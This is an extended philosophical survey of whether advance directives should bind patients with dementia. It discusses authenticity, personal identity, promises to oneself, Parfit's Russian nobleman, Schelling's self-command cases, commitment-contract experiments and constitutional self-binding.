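Carter offers such an account. She wants a single principle, *determining authenticity*, to replace both respect for autonomy and beneficence in decisions for patients who cannot decide for themselves. She first rejects the idea that authentic values must fit a coherent life story. At 18 she was certain her life would be incomplete unless she could pursue a career in music, but she later gave up that belief. A coherence requirement that rules out such changes is neither achievable nor desirable, while one that allows any change traceable through a person's life also allows Margo's happiness as a development in her story.

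Carter instead adapts an idea from the philosopher John Christman, who holds that a desire or value is authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it after reflecting on it in a variety of circumstances. Margo cannot reflect in this way, so her surrogate must do it for her, using her behaviour, stated preferences and mood. The surrogate imagines Margo as she is now, but able to reflect on her directive and her present preferences. Carter concludes that Margo would be much more likely to feel alienated from the directive than from her wish to go on living, because she is so content, and that doctors should therefore overrule the directive.

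One objection is that Margo might want something different if she could think about her life as a whole again, because she might begin to worry about how dementia affects it. Carter admits that this is conceivable but thinks it irrelevant without evidence that Margo has such worries now. Margo will always have dementia, so she will not recover and regret the decision. Carter uses this to distinguish her from an alcoholic who gives his partner the key to his wine cooler and asks her not to return it, even if he begs. The alcoholic is likely to disown his craving once it passes.

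Carter's account therefore depends heavily on permanence. Suppose Dworkin's deranged Jehovah's Witness never recovered, and after years of calm indifference to his faith needed blood. Carter's test would seem to favour the transfusion. Franklin-Hall would still give his faith some weight if the injury had destroyed his ability to understand it. The man will never regret the transfusion if his condition is permanent, but that does not mean he ever gave up his convictions. Carter also goes further than Christman, who requires people to be able to reflect without "constriction, pathology, or manipulation". A surrogate's reflection can help work out what Margo would say, but it does not give her the ability Christman requires.

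Carter does not want to abandon directives. Margo's is a simple one to overrule, because the treatment is painless and she refused it only because she did not want to live with dementia. Suppose she had also refused cardiopulmonary resuscitation because it was unlikely to work if she became frail, and she did not want to be hurt for nothing. Her being happy now is no reason to think she minds pain less, so doctors should follow that refusal. Similarly, if a patient refused an operation because it would probably leave her incontinent, her surrogate should assume she still objects, unless she has been incontinent at times without seeming to mind.

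If a woman writes only "no chemotherapy" in her directive, her surrogate cannot tell whether she feared the side effects or life with dementia. Carter recommends that people discuss and record their reasons, so that others can check whether those reasons still apply.

### Does dementia spoil the life before it?

Someone could accept that Margo is happy and would not disown her happiness, yet think that years of dementia make her life as a whole worse. In *Eudaimonia and well-being*, Philippa Byers finds versions of this thought in several defences of directives. The legal scholar Norman Cantor fears that dementia would "soil" the personality he has cultivated and wants others to remember. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that a period of severe dementia can affect the meaning and value of the life before it. David DeGrazia, also a philosopher, thinks that a bad ending can damage the life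 story a person has created. Dworkin also compares a life to a narrative, though Byers notes that he makes the claim about damage less strongly.

Byers argues that dementia takes away a possible future but leaves the value of the past intact. She contrasts it with discovering that one's partner has always led a double life, which does reduce the value of the years together because they were never what they seemed. A diagnosis of dementia does not reveal that a woman's earlier work or friendships were fake. If they were valuable at the time, they remain valuable, and letting her die early does not preserve their value.

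Byers also draws on the philosopher David Velleman, who thinks that well-being at a moment and well-being over a lifetime are separate kinds of value. Neither can be reduced to the other, and lifetime well-being does not automatically take priority. It follows that Margo's enjoyment matters even if it contributes nothing to her life story.

This is a good answer to Cantor's image of a soiled personality, but it does not refute every version of the claim. Velleman accepts that the order of good and bad periods can affect how well a life goes, and people generally prefer a life that improves to one that declines. A defender of Dworkin could therefore admit that dementia does not diminish Margo's past achievements and still think her life would have been better with a different ending. Byers does not argue that present interests always outweigh earlier wishes. Her argument makes directives harder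 to defend, because their defenders can no longer treat a patient's happiness as if it had almost no value.

The size of the supposed damage also matters. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska argues that a period of senility can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life story, whereas the patient's survival is at stake now. Jaworska would sometimes let the patient's interest in surviving prevail even if the patient no longer has the capacities of a person. This is plausible for a patient who still enjoys her life, but less so for one who is barely conscious.

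### One patient at three stages

Suppose a woman called Ruth signs a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness once she has Alzheimer's disease, because she thinks being dependent would be degrading. She later develops pneumonia, which oral antibiotics would probably cure. If her dementia is mild, she understands the choice and asks for treatment. If it is moderate, she no longer understands the directive, but she loves her daughter's visits and insists on helping to lay the table. If it is severe, she is barely conscious and recognises nobody, though she can still feel comfort and pain.

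| What has authority | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past competent decisions (Dworkin) | Treat | Withhold | Withhold |
| Present best interests | Treat | Treat | Little benefit either way |
| Values the patient still holds | Treat | Treat | Probably withhold |
| Present exercise of will | Treat | Treat | Depends on whether she can still choose |
| Settled disposition | Treat | Treat | Unclear |
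| Past values never revised, and present ones | Treat | Weigh both | Probably withhold |

While her dementia is mild, Ruth can still decide about antibiotics, so the directive has not yet taken effect. Dworkin would normally agree. In her 2004 paper for the President's Council, Dresser suggests that without a clear directive, a family's refusal of oral antibiotics for a patient with mild dementia could be unacceptable.

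The main disagreement is about the moderate stage. Dworkin would withhold the antibiotics because Ruth never competently changed her mind. Dresser would give them because she enjoys her life, Jaworska because she values her daughter, and Carter because her objection to dependence no longer seems to be part of her settled disposition. Shiffrin's argument also supports treatment, since it would let Ruth go on making choices. Franklin-Hall would count both her former horror of dependence and her present attachments, and his method does not clearly favour either.

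By the severe stage, Ruth has lost most of the reasons that earlier supported treating her. Under Dresser's standard, her remaining interests are in comfort and freedom from pain, while under Jaworska's 1999 view, the surrogate would return to Ruth's former values. Which former values to use is uncertain. Franklin-Hall observes that a surrogate could use the values Ruth held before dementia, or the last ones she held while impaired, which would include her love for her daughter. Carter's test raises a similar problem, because Ruth's contentment in the moderate stage may still be the best evidence of her settled disposition.

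The views are more likely to agree when treatment is painful and unlikely to work. Dresser finds major surgery or chemotherapy in moderate dementia a much harder decision than antibiotics in mild dementia, because the patient may not understand or remember why she is suffering. If Ruth had refused resuscitation partly to avoid pointless injury, Dworkin would follow her refusal because it was her past decision, and Carter would follow it because her aversion to pain has probably not changed. Dresser could reach the same result by weighing the likely pain against the small chance of benefit.

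## Does it matter whether the later self is the same person?

Most of the arguments so far assume that the woman who signed a directive and the patient who now needs antibiotics are the same person. Dworkin needs this assumption, since he defends only a right to shape one's own life. Dresser challenged it in her 1986 article. If severe dementia ends one person's existence and leaves a different person in her body, the directive is an instruction from one person to let another die. DeGrazia calls this "the someone else problem".

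### The psychological account

The challenge relies on a theory about what keeps a person in existence over time. On the usual reading of John Locke, someone alive today is the same person as someone in the past if she remembers what that earlier person did. Later versions of this *psychological account* add other connections, such as the one between forming an intention and later carrying it out (DeGrazia 2003, *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*). The connections can also form a chain, so a woman of 80 who has forgotten her schooldays is still the same person as the schoolgirl if she remembers being 50 and could remember school then.

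Many people find the account plausible in imaginary cases. *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment about a man called Jim, in which doctors move his brain into a new body. Participants agreed that the recipient was Jim if his memories survived the operation, and disagreed if they did not. Someone with late Alzheimer's disease may have lost nearly all her memories and plans, so the same reasoning suggests that she is no longer the person who signed.

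That conclusion does not automatically follow, because Alzheimer's disease develops gradually. A patient on Tuesday has almost all the habits, beliefs and feelings she had on Monday, so an unbroken chain may connect her to the woman who signed. Anyone who thinks the chain breaks has to say how much of her psychology must carry over from one day to the next to keep it intact.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that someone can remain the same person with little psychological continuity, even after a great deal of forgetting and change of character, partly because promises, contracts and criminal responsibility all depend on that assumption. On this view, most people with dementia would remain who they were. Their identity would be in doubt only when they had very little mental life left, and by then they might not be *persons* in the sense most of these philosophers use, meaning beings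 capable of complex forms of consciousness such as planning and awareness of themselves over time.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the challenge to the authority of a person's earlier values works best if dementia produces a new person, because one person has no right to take over another's affairs. But some philosophers doubt that dementia or brain damage ever does this, which greatly limits the challenge. A patient who still loves her daughter is plainly a person, but she also has a good claim to be the person who raised that daughter.

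### A property right over one's successor

Suppose dementia ends a person's existence but leaves behind a conscious being who is not a person. Buchanan and Brock argued in 1990 that the earlier person would still have "something like a property right" to decide what happens to this successor. They compare this to people's right to decide what happens to their corpses, even though they will no longer exist. An advance directive would therefore be binding even if the patient is no longer the person who wrote it.

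The encyclopedia calls the extension to conscious beings controversial. A corpse cannot suffer or be deprived of pleasure, but a patient with severe dementia can. Owning an animal may be a closer comparison, since an owner is allowed to have a dog put down painlessly but not to let it starve. A similar right might let the earlier person refuse antibiotics for her successor, but not pain relief. Buchanan and Brock would still have to explain why having once occupied a body gives someone the right to end a life that another being enjoys. They cannot use Dworkin's answer that death is in the patient's own deeper interests, because those interests belonged to somebody else.

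### Persons, animals and minds

DeGrazia rejects the assumption that people cannot exist without being persons. Newborns are not capable of the complex forms of consciousness that personhood requires, so if the assumption were true, nobody would ever have been a newborn. He prefers the *biological view*, developed most fully by the philosopher Eric Olson, on which each of us is a human animal and exists as long as that animal is alive. Being a person is then a phase of life, like childhood. A woman with severe dementia may have stopped being a person, but she still exists, and she is the one who signed the directive.

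DeGrazia needs to show more than that people can survive the loss of personhood. According to the encyclopedia, if a person's psychology determines who she is, a drastic enough change in it could still replace her with someone new. The biological view rules this out, but it has difficulty with transplants. If surgeons moved a woman's cerebrum into another body and her mental life continued there, most people would say she had gone with it, even though the original animal was still breathing. DeGrazia replies that people identify so strongly with their mental lives that they confuse what they care about with what they are.

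McMahan tries to accommodate the intuitions that a person would go with her cerebrum if it were transplanted and that she would survive severe dementia. He thinks people are embodied minds who continue to exist as long as enough of the same brain can still produce consciousness. DeGrazia objects that this view makes people parts of animals instead of animals. The dispute hardly matters for advance directives, since DeGrazia and McMahan agree that a conscious patient with dementia is the same individual as before.

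### Concern that weakens

McMahan argues that how much an earlier self should care about a later one depends on more than whether they are the same person. People usually assume that everyone has a special, self-interested concern for their whole future, which philosophers call *prudential concern*. McMahan thinks this concern should weaken as the psychological ties between two stages of a life weaken. On his view, a healthy woman of 50 who learns that she will have a painful illness at 60 has strong reason to worry. If she learns instead that she will have it at 85, with severe dementia, she has less self-interested reason to worry, even though the pain will be hers and will hurt just as much.

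On McMahan's account, the interests that Dworkin treats as a patient's most important ones matter much less to her once she has few ties to the self who chose them. Her old wishes and her present interests then conflict almost as if they belonged to two people.

McMahan supports following the advance directive. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* (Ott, 2009) reproduces his main example, in which a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work is in the very early stages of Alzheimer's disease. She thinks living with dementia would be horribly degrading and worse than ceasing to exist, but she expects her life to be worth living while she is still competent. McMahan sides with this earlier self because she is rational and autonomous, and because her interests belong to the longer and more substantial part of the life, whose stages are closely connected.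 He also thinks the later patient has no strong interest in staying alive. She has few psychological ties even to her own future, so on his theory she loses less by dying than a person would.

Ott finds this inconsistent. If weak ties make the life as a whole matter less to the patient, they should also weaken the authority of a directive written much earlier in that life. McMahan could answer that the directive protects the earlier self, who has an interest in how the life she built will end. But this answer works only if the years of dementia are an important part of that life, which the weak ties make doubtful.

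Ott looks for a firmer connection in the work of the philosopher Lynne Baker, who thinks a human organism constitutes a person in roughly the way a piece of bronze constitutes a statue. On this view, the organism that is now ill is the same one that signed when it constituted a person, so the signer was not deciding for someone else. But this does not explain why the organism's earlier decision should outweigh its present pleasures.

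DeGrazia suggests that strong concern for the later self is justified if the earlier self regards the years of dementia as a true part of her life story. Jaworska objects in the encyclopedia that this would make prudential concern partly a matter of choice. A man who deludes himself into including a stranger's life in his own story does not gain a self-interested reason to worry about the stranger's future.

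Jaworska also rejects McMahan's conclusion about survival. She agrees that an earlier person's strong interests can outweigh a later patient's trivial ones, but staying alive is not trivial. If the earlier self wanted to die only to avoid complicating her relations with relatives she did not much care about, that preference should surely give way to the patient's interest in surviving. Jaworska thinks that even a serious wish to protect one's life story should give way, partly because the patient's interest is active, meaning she still has a stake in what happens to her.

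The disagreement depends on how bad death is for someone who cannot think much about the future. McMahan's position is more plausible when a patient retains almost nothing from one day to the next, although even she could enjoy tomorrow if she lived. It is much less plausible when she recognises her visitors and looks forward to seeing them. Hawkins notes in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* that McMahan, like Dworkin, sees no conflict in such cases between respecting a patient's autonomy and doing what is good for her. If Jaworska is right about survival, the two do conflict.

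### When relatives see a different person

Psychologists have studied when people feel that illness has made someone a different person. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 volunteers from online support groups, most of them patients' spouses or partners. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, inappropriate or less empathetic. The other 58, a comparison group, had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

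The volunteers rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and 15 other traits, such as curiosity and humour. They also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Frontotemporal dementia disrupted perceived identity most, scoring 0.45 standard deviations above Alzheimer's disease and a very large 1.54 above ALS. Alzheimer's disease scored 1.05 above ALS. The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so general severity does not explain the pattern.

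Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted perceived loss of identity, controlling for the others. When moral change rose by one standard deviation, identity change rose by 0.73. The figure for language problems was 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, moral change was again the only significant predictor, at a little over 0.5. But the estimate for memory loss in that group was 0.28, and the sample of 114 patients could easily have been too small to detect a real but smaller effect.

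These results count against the idea that relatives judge identity mainly by memory, as a simple reading of Locke would suggest. A woman who forgets names but is as kind as ever will usually still seem like herself. But the same volunteers rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a husband who already felt that his wife had become a stranger may have judged her character more harshly. Few of them can have meant that the patient was literally a different person. When they rated how far the patient was "still the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5, the average for frontotemporal dementia was 2.99, close to the midpoint.

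### Does seeing the same person mean following the directive?

Philosophers who worry about identity usually assume that a directive has more authority if the patient is still the person who wrote it. Ordinary people often draw the opposite conclusion. Earp and colleagues asked participants about a woman with late-stage dementia who had signed a directive refusing treatment but was now happy and had an easily curable illness. Almost everyone who thought she was "still her true self" wanted doctors to treat her despite the directive. They may have thought that if she was still herself, she could change her mind.

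Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives* (2024), tested whether people's decisions depend on who the patient is. They asked 1,445 Americans, none much older than 50, to imagine themselves, their best friend or a stranger. In each story, that person states a treatment preference while competent, then develops Alzheimer's disease and expresses the opposite preference about a fatal but treatable illness. Most participants followed the later wish, but they were less willing to when the patient was their own future self.

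| Whose future | Followed a later wish for treatment | Followed a later refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's | 78% | 64% |
| A best friend's | 77% | 63% |
| One's own | 59% | 54% |

When the later patient wanted treatment, 75% of participants thought that the stranger was still their true self, but only 51% thought so about themselves. The effects were fairly small. The tendency to treat oneself differently explained about 2.6% of the variation in decisions, and true-self judgments explained about 6.8%. The link between true-self judgments and following the later wish disappeared when participants imagined that they or their friend had first wanted treatment and later refused it. Patients who wanted treatment were always happy and those who refused it were always depressed, so participants may have been responding to mood as well as to the patient's wishes.

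Toomey and colleagues suggest that surrogates may underestimate how often patients would have wanted their earlier preference upheld. This is useful to know if the surrogate's job is to decide as the patient would have, but it does not show that the patient's earlier view is the right one to follow. Healthy people imagining their own dementia may know their present reasons better than anyone else, but may also find it harder to side with their later self.

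Such experiments cannot establish whether a patient is literally the same individual, because people who speak of a "true self" or say that someone "seems like a stranger" mean something else. A woman who calls her husband a stranger usually still thinks of him as her husband. Earp and colleagues claim only that consistent judgments by the people concerned deserve some weight in ethics, and that others can discount those judgments if an irrelevant factor turns out to influence them.

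People are less inclined to say that someone has become a different person when their character improves than when it worsens. Earp and colleagues describe a study by Kevin Tobia about a man who joins a research project and then has an accident that changes his moral character. Participants tended to let him have his data destroyed if he had become a better man, but not if he had become a worse one. In a later study across several countries, lawyers showed some of the same bias but were more likely to regard him as the same man and to protect his right to withdraw. The lawyers' view is better, because a man does not lose his claim to his own data by becoming selfish.

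### A change of values is not a change of person

A woman who loses her religion at 40 may reject much of what she used to live for. She still remembers her old faith, recognises her children and carries out plans she made years earlier, so even the psychological account gives no reason to think that she has ceased to exist. She has the same right to run her life as she had before, including the right to revoke a refusal of blood transfusions that she once signed.

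A competent later self would be free to decide how to live whether or not she was the same person as before. If she were a new person, she would have rights of her own, and the old one could not tell her how to live. Identity would affect what she owed other people, because a new person could say that she had never taken out the mortgage or made the marriage vows, though nobody accepts that excuse from a convert.

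A person with severe dementia may also have lost her religion, but she cannot consider it and decide against it. *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) bases the earlier self's authority on this difference. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order volition, a wish about which of one's desires should lead to action, such as a smoker's wish to act on her desire to quit and not on her craving. On this view, the earlier self should usually prevail, especially when the patient can no longer form such wishes or meaningfully reject her old values. The woman who left her religion at 40 can do both, however much she has changed.

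## Can people bind themselves while they can still change their minds?

Suppose the woman who left her religion at 40 had asked a friend, when she was 25, to hold her to her faith whatever she said later. The arguments for following Margo's directive would not justify the friend in doing this, because they depend on Margo having lost the ability to decide. Even Dworkin, who would enforce directives against contented patients, would give a transfusion to the lucid Jehovah's Witness who asks for one. Yet competent people often try to bind themselves by making resolutions, setting deadlines and telling friends to take away their car keys.

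### Whoever can bind can release

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws because he can repeal any that trouble him, and "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". In 1959, the philosopher Marcus Singer used the same idea to argue that there are no duties to oneself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* explains, Singer held that if you owe someone a duty, that person has a right and can give it up, as a lender can cancel a debt. A person who owed a duty to herself could therefore release herself from it, but Singer thought nobody can release themselves from a duty. In his view, a woman who promises herself to drink less is only expressing a firm intention.

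Many followers of Kant reply that people cannot waive certain duties to themselves, such as the duty of self-respect, because these duties rest on features of a person that nobody can give up at will. This argument does not apply to promises to oneself. A resolution to run every morning comes only from the will of the person who made it, and that person can apparently cancel it at will.

Connie Rosati defends promises to oneself more directly. If a man has promised to collect a friend from the airport, and knows the friend would let him off if he asked, he still has to turn up unless he asks. Similarly, someone who can release herself from a promise is bound until she does. Paul Schofield objects that she is then like a detainee with the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, answers that releasing oneself is harder than turning a key. Kanygina (2021) gives one reason in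 *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, arguing that a release counts only if the person makes it autonomously. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from a duty to protect his health. A scientist who takes the same drug after careful thought, judging the possible discovery worth the risk, has released herself.

Schaab also suggests that people owe some duties to themselves in a particular role. For example, a philosopher who feels like playing video games cannot use that desire to excuse himself from finishing a paper, because he does not have it *as a philosopher*. This is less convincing, because it does not explain why what he wants as a philosopher should settle the question when the decision also affects the rest of his life.

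If Kanygina is right, promises to oneself restrict how people may change their minds. A diabetic who eats a piece of cake after telling herself that one can do no harm is still breaking her promise. Someone who promised herself to save for a laptop and then gets a pay rise can reasonably drop the plan. The woman who gave up her religion after years of thought meets any plausible standard for a careful decision, so the promise she made at 25 no longer binds her.

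Schofield tries to get a firmer bond by giving the right to complain to the same person at another time. He argues that a young smoker cannot waive her duty not to give herself lung cancer, because that right belongs to her in thirty years, and she does not yet occupy that point of view. Schaab replies that this makes people's relations with their own future too much like relations with strangers. It is normally wrong to put one person through a painful operation to spare others a larger total of small pains, but it is reasonable to have a painful operation next month to avoid years of discomfort. Even if Schofield can answer this, his argument mostly protects later selves from earlier ones, so it gives the woman of 25 little help in controlling what she does at 40.

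### The Russian nobleman

*Later selves and moral principles* (1973), by the philosopher Derek Parfit, describes a man who gives his wife the power to hold him to an earlier decision. Parfit returned to the case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks for her consent and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

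Parfit accepts that people can normally release others from promises made to them, whatever the promise says. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The exception is when something impairs a person's judgment, so a friend who has promised a smoker never to hand over cigarettes can ignore the smoker's begging. But nothing impairs the nobleman's judgment. Parfit argues that the wife can consider herself still bound only if she thinks she made her promise to a different person, the young man she married. On that view, the young man can no longer release her, just as a dead friend cannot release anyone from a promise to look after his children.

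Parfit divides a life into successive "selves" where the psychological connections between its parts become weak, much as historians divide Russia into the Empire and the Soviet Union. He does not mean that the husband is literally a different human being. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that this view has awkward consequences. If, as Parfit finds plausible, a self can commit only itself, the young man had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. The wife has also lived through some twenty years, so her promise may have weakened as much as his ideals. And if the young man has in effect died, she is his widow, whereas the document requires the consent of his wife. Beck's more serious point is that a man who loses his socialism keeps most of his memories, traits and projects. Since the wife made her promise to the whole man, much of the person she promised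 is now asking her to forget it.

Parfit's own view of future selves also counts against the young man. Parfit compares them to future generations, who have no vote and need protection, and concludes that people should not do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. The young man seems to be doing something like this when he gives away the older man's property because he expects to disagree with him.

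Many readers nevertheless sympathise with the wife who refuses, perhaps simply because they prefer the young man's politics. He could instead have been a reactionary who made her promise never to let the peasants have the land, and who came to believe in middle age that it belonged to the people who farmed it. Her refusal would then show the same loyalty to the young man, but it would be much harder to admire.

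The older man should therefore be able to release her from the promise. She can reasonably insist that he explain himself and wait a few months, in case he is only frightened by a bad harvest. After that she no longer owes the young man a refusal. She may still refuse, though, because the document gives her a veto, and she can use it for the peasants' sake if she believes they have a just claim to the land. The young man could also have promised the land to the peasants themselves. Only the peasants could then have released him from his promise.

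### Temptation and conviction

Economists came to the subject through a simpler kind of change, in which people reconsider their spending plans. In a paper published in 1955–56, Robert Strotz argued that people who discount the future at a constant rate will stick to their plan if nothing else changes, but those who give extra weight to whatever is immediate will want to abandon it as each temptation arrives. Someone who foresees this may use *precommitment*, which means restricting their own later options, as Ulysses did in the story that opens Strotz's paper.

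Economists often represent the extra weight people give the present by a number, β, which multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate. A person whose β is 1 has no such bias. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, estimated an average β of 0.55 among members of a gym in the American Midwest, and a long-run benefit of $9.66 from each visit. Imagine a member who finds the effort of going as bad as losing $7. A week ahead, she discounts the effort and the benefit equally, so she wants to go. On the day, she counts the effort in full but values the benefit at only 0.55 × $9.66, or about $5.31, so she stays at home. The members also underestimated this bias, on average predicting their behaviour as if β would be 0.84. With that prediction, she would expect to value the benefit at about $8.11 on the day, more than the $7 effort, and so would expect to go.

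In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used Ulysses as the model for a general theory of self-binding. He argued that people can make rational plans but tend to depart from them, so they achieve rationality indirectly, by making it harder to change course. A smoker who tells her friends she is giving up, for instance, makes it more embarrassing to start again.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguished conflicts in which people try to defeat their own later preferences from ordinary variety in what people want. One traveller expects to enjoy the late film, so he asks for a hotel room with a television. Another expects to watch it but wishes he would not, so he asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

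The second traveller will probably be glad in the morning that he slept. The gym member wants to go when she thinks about it a week ahead, and a week later she will wish she had gone. Their preferences reverse only near the temptation, so people who help them resist are serving values they hold for most of their lives. The nobleman's new view, by contrast, does not disappear when the estate is out of sight, and the longer he holds it, the smaller the share of his life in which he held his earlier view. The theory of precommitment explains why the young man might want to bind his later self, but the usual reason for holding him to it, that he will soon be himself again, does not apply.

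### Which self should a bystander help?

Schelling begins with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has bitten off Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith comes to seal the wound with a red-hot iron. Ahab understands what will happen if the wound stays open, but he plainly begs the men not to burn him, and three sailors hold him down. Schelling first thought this an easy case, since Ahab would surely be grateful afterwards.

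Schelling then begins to doubt that gratitude proves anything. If someone hurts one man to save another, the second man's thanks do not show that the act was right, and the Ahab who recovers may be like that second man. A person who is not in pain also cannot easily judge whether an hour of agony is worth the years that follow. Schelling compares this to the difficulty economists have deciding whether one person's pleasure outweighs another's pain. He concludes that he is "taking sides" with the Ahab who wants to live, not measuring anything. He notices a similar bias in his view of people who refuse to get up in the morning, because he writes about them only when he is awake.

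Schelling's harder case is a patient who pleads every night to be allowed to die and is relieved every midday that nobody listened. The night-time self may be overreacting to darkness and exhaustion, or the daytime self may have forgotten how bad the nights are. Schelling suggests that looking for the authentic self may be a mistake, because both may be authentic. If so, a bystander has to be fair to two selves with opposite needs.

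This is too pessimistic about Ahab, who refuses for only minutes and wants to live both before and after. We can also ask him again once he knows the pain. Schelling imagines that the other leg becomes infected too, and asks whether the grateful patient would withdraw his thanks for fear that the sailors will do it again. If Ahab remembers the iron and still agrees to a second burning, he does so knowing what he will suffer. If he says that he would rather have died, the sailors have a strong reason not to repeat it.

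A bystander should therefore ask which preference the person returns to once the pressure has passed and they can remember both states. An earlier request to be restrained strengthens the case for resisting the later wish, because it shows that the person foresaw the conflict and chose between the two preferences. Schelling mentions another clue, proposed by Elster, which is that usually only one of the two selves plans ahead while the other is absorbed in the present episode. A drinker who hands over his keys before a party is planning for midnight, when he won't be thinking about the morning. This clue doesn't help with the nobleman, who plans as carefully at 50 as he did at 25.

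When the signs are unclear, delay is usually better than enforcing either wish. A friend can keep the keys until morning, and the patient's carers can treat the pain and ask again later. Delay favours the earlier self only for a while. If a competent person still objects after time to think, a bystander should normally give way, at least where the decision mainly affects that person. Bystanders also have their own interests. Schelling admits that since he gave up smoking he prefers people near him not to smoke, so he is not neutral between a smoker's wish to quit and the later wish for a cigarette.

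According to Schelling, someone who checked into a weight-loss camp in the United States in 1982 could not authorise the managers to keep him there once he asked to leave. Courts enforced promises to other people but not vows to oneself. Schelling thought this might be a gap in the law, and imagined people volunteering for a register of those whom bartenders may not serve. But he worried that the wrong self might sign first. Circumstances might also change, as when a smoker who had bound herself to pay a penalty if she smoked learned that she was terminally ill and might as well enjoy a cigarette. Employers, judges or spouses might demand "voluntary" vows in exchange for something else. He recommended only cautious experiments, and in a footnote discussed the best-known proposal, commitment contracts between psychiatrists and their patients.

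### Do people who bind themselves know themselves?

A bystander could treat a person's decision to bind herself as good evidence if people usually made such decisions because they understood their own weaknesses. To test this, Carrera and colleagues offered each of 1,248 gym members a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if the member visited at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. Someone confident of her self-control has no reason to choose the conditional payment, since she could take the guaranteed $80 and go anyway. Yet 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16. The incentive also increased attendance, by about 3.5 visits among members randomly assigned the 12-visit version.

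The same members could also choose to receive the $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% did so. Carrera and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that about half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. Few people can need protection from both too little exercise and too much, so the earlier results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than most researchers would have thought. The researchers checked whether members had confused the two offers, and concluded that many had misjudged what the contracts were worth to them.

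Another part of the experiment supports this. When the researchers showed some members their past attendance and told them that people at the gym tended to overestimate future visits, fewer of them took the contracts to exercise more. Someone who understands her weakness may also expect to miss the target and lose the money. The researchers estimate that those who took the contracts were worse off on average by the equivalent of $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for the 12-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract. These figures depend on their model of what exercise is worth, but the contracts to exercise less still make it hard to treat signing up as proof that people understand their own weakness.

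The members did know, however, that they needed some help. The researchers also asked how much they would pay to receive a small reward for each visit, and compared the answers with what the members expected to earn from it. On average, members valued the push itself, apart from the money, at between $1.78 and $3.00 for each extra visit. But this measure of self-knowledge did not predict who would take a contract.

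John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, found a similar result with higher stakes. Low-income savers in the Philippines could open an account that required regular instalments and choose their own penalty for missing them. Average bank savings rose considerably, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that many chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems. People who seemed more aware of these problems were less likely to open an account, but chose larger penalties when they did.

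Laboratory studies have mostly measured how much people reverse their choices, not whether they foresee doing so. Carrera and colleagues describe an exception, in which Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin compared how much work students wanted to do, expected to do and actually did. Augenblick and Rabin's method assumes that people can predict how burdensome future effort will be, which is more reasonable for a set task in a laboratory than for a month of gym visits, when someone may fall ill or have to work late. That uncertainty is one reason a person who knows her weaknesses well might still refuse to bind herself.

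The experiments concern exercise and savings, not deep convictions, and the penalties were small. They still give a bystander reason to ask what the person expected when she signed, and to be wary of arrangements with no way out.

### Constitutions

Hobbes argued that a sovereign could repeal any law that troubled him. Spinoza thought that kings could follow Ulysses' example by telling their judges to ignore any royal command that broke established law. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster applied the comparison to democracies. Voters who fear their own impulsiveness can make parts of a constitution hard to amend, give some powers to judges, and let a central bank set interest rates so that politicians cannot cut them before an election.

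Elster partly withdrew this argument in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), because people who write constitutions often aim to bind others, such as future majorities, rather than themselves. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, but a majority that entrenches its own view of property or religion also binds the minority who voted against it and people not yet born. Dworkin's right to shape one's own life cannot justify binding these other people. An assembly that makes itself wait between two readings of a bill is closer to Ulysses, because it briefly restrains the legislators who imposed the wait and leaves them free to decide.

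The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a different objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He argues that even if the same people were present throughout, a bill of rights enforced by judges would not be like a drinker handing over his car keys. The drinker knows in advance that he will want to drive and why he should not. Citizens sincerely disagree about what rights people have, and entrenching one answer settles that disagreement in favour of one side. If many of them later change their minds, they may have been persuaded by better arguments, and nobody is entitled to assume that they have given in to weakness.

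Waldron illustrates this with a woman called Bridget, who has long been torn between two forms of religious belief. One day she commits herself to one of them, locks away her theology books and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. Months later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. The friend should return it, because Bridget wants the books in order to use her judgment, and refusing would not protect that judgment from a passing temptation.

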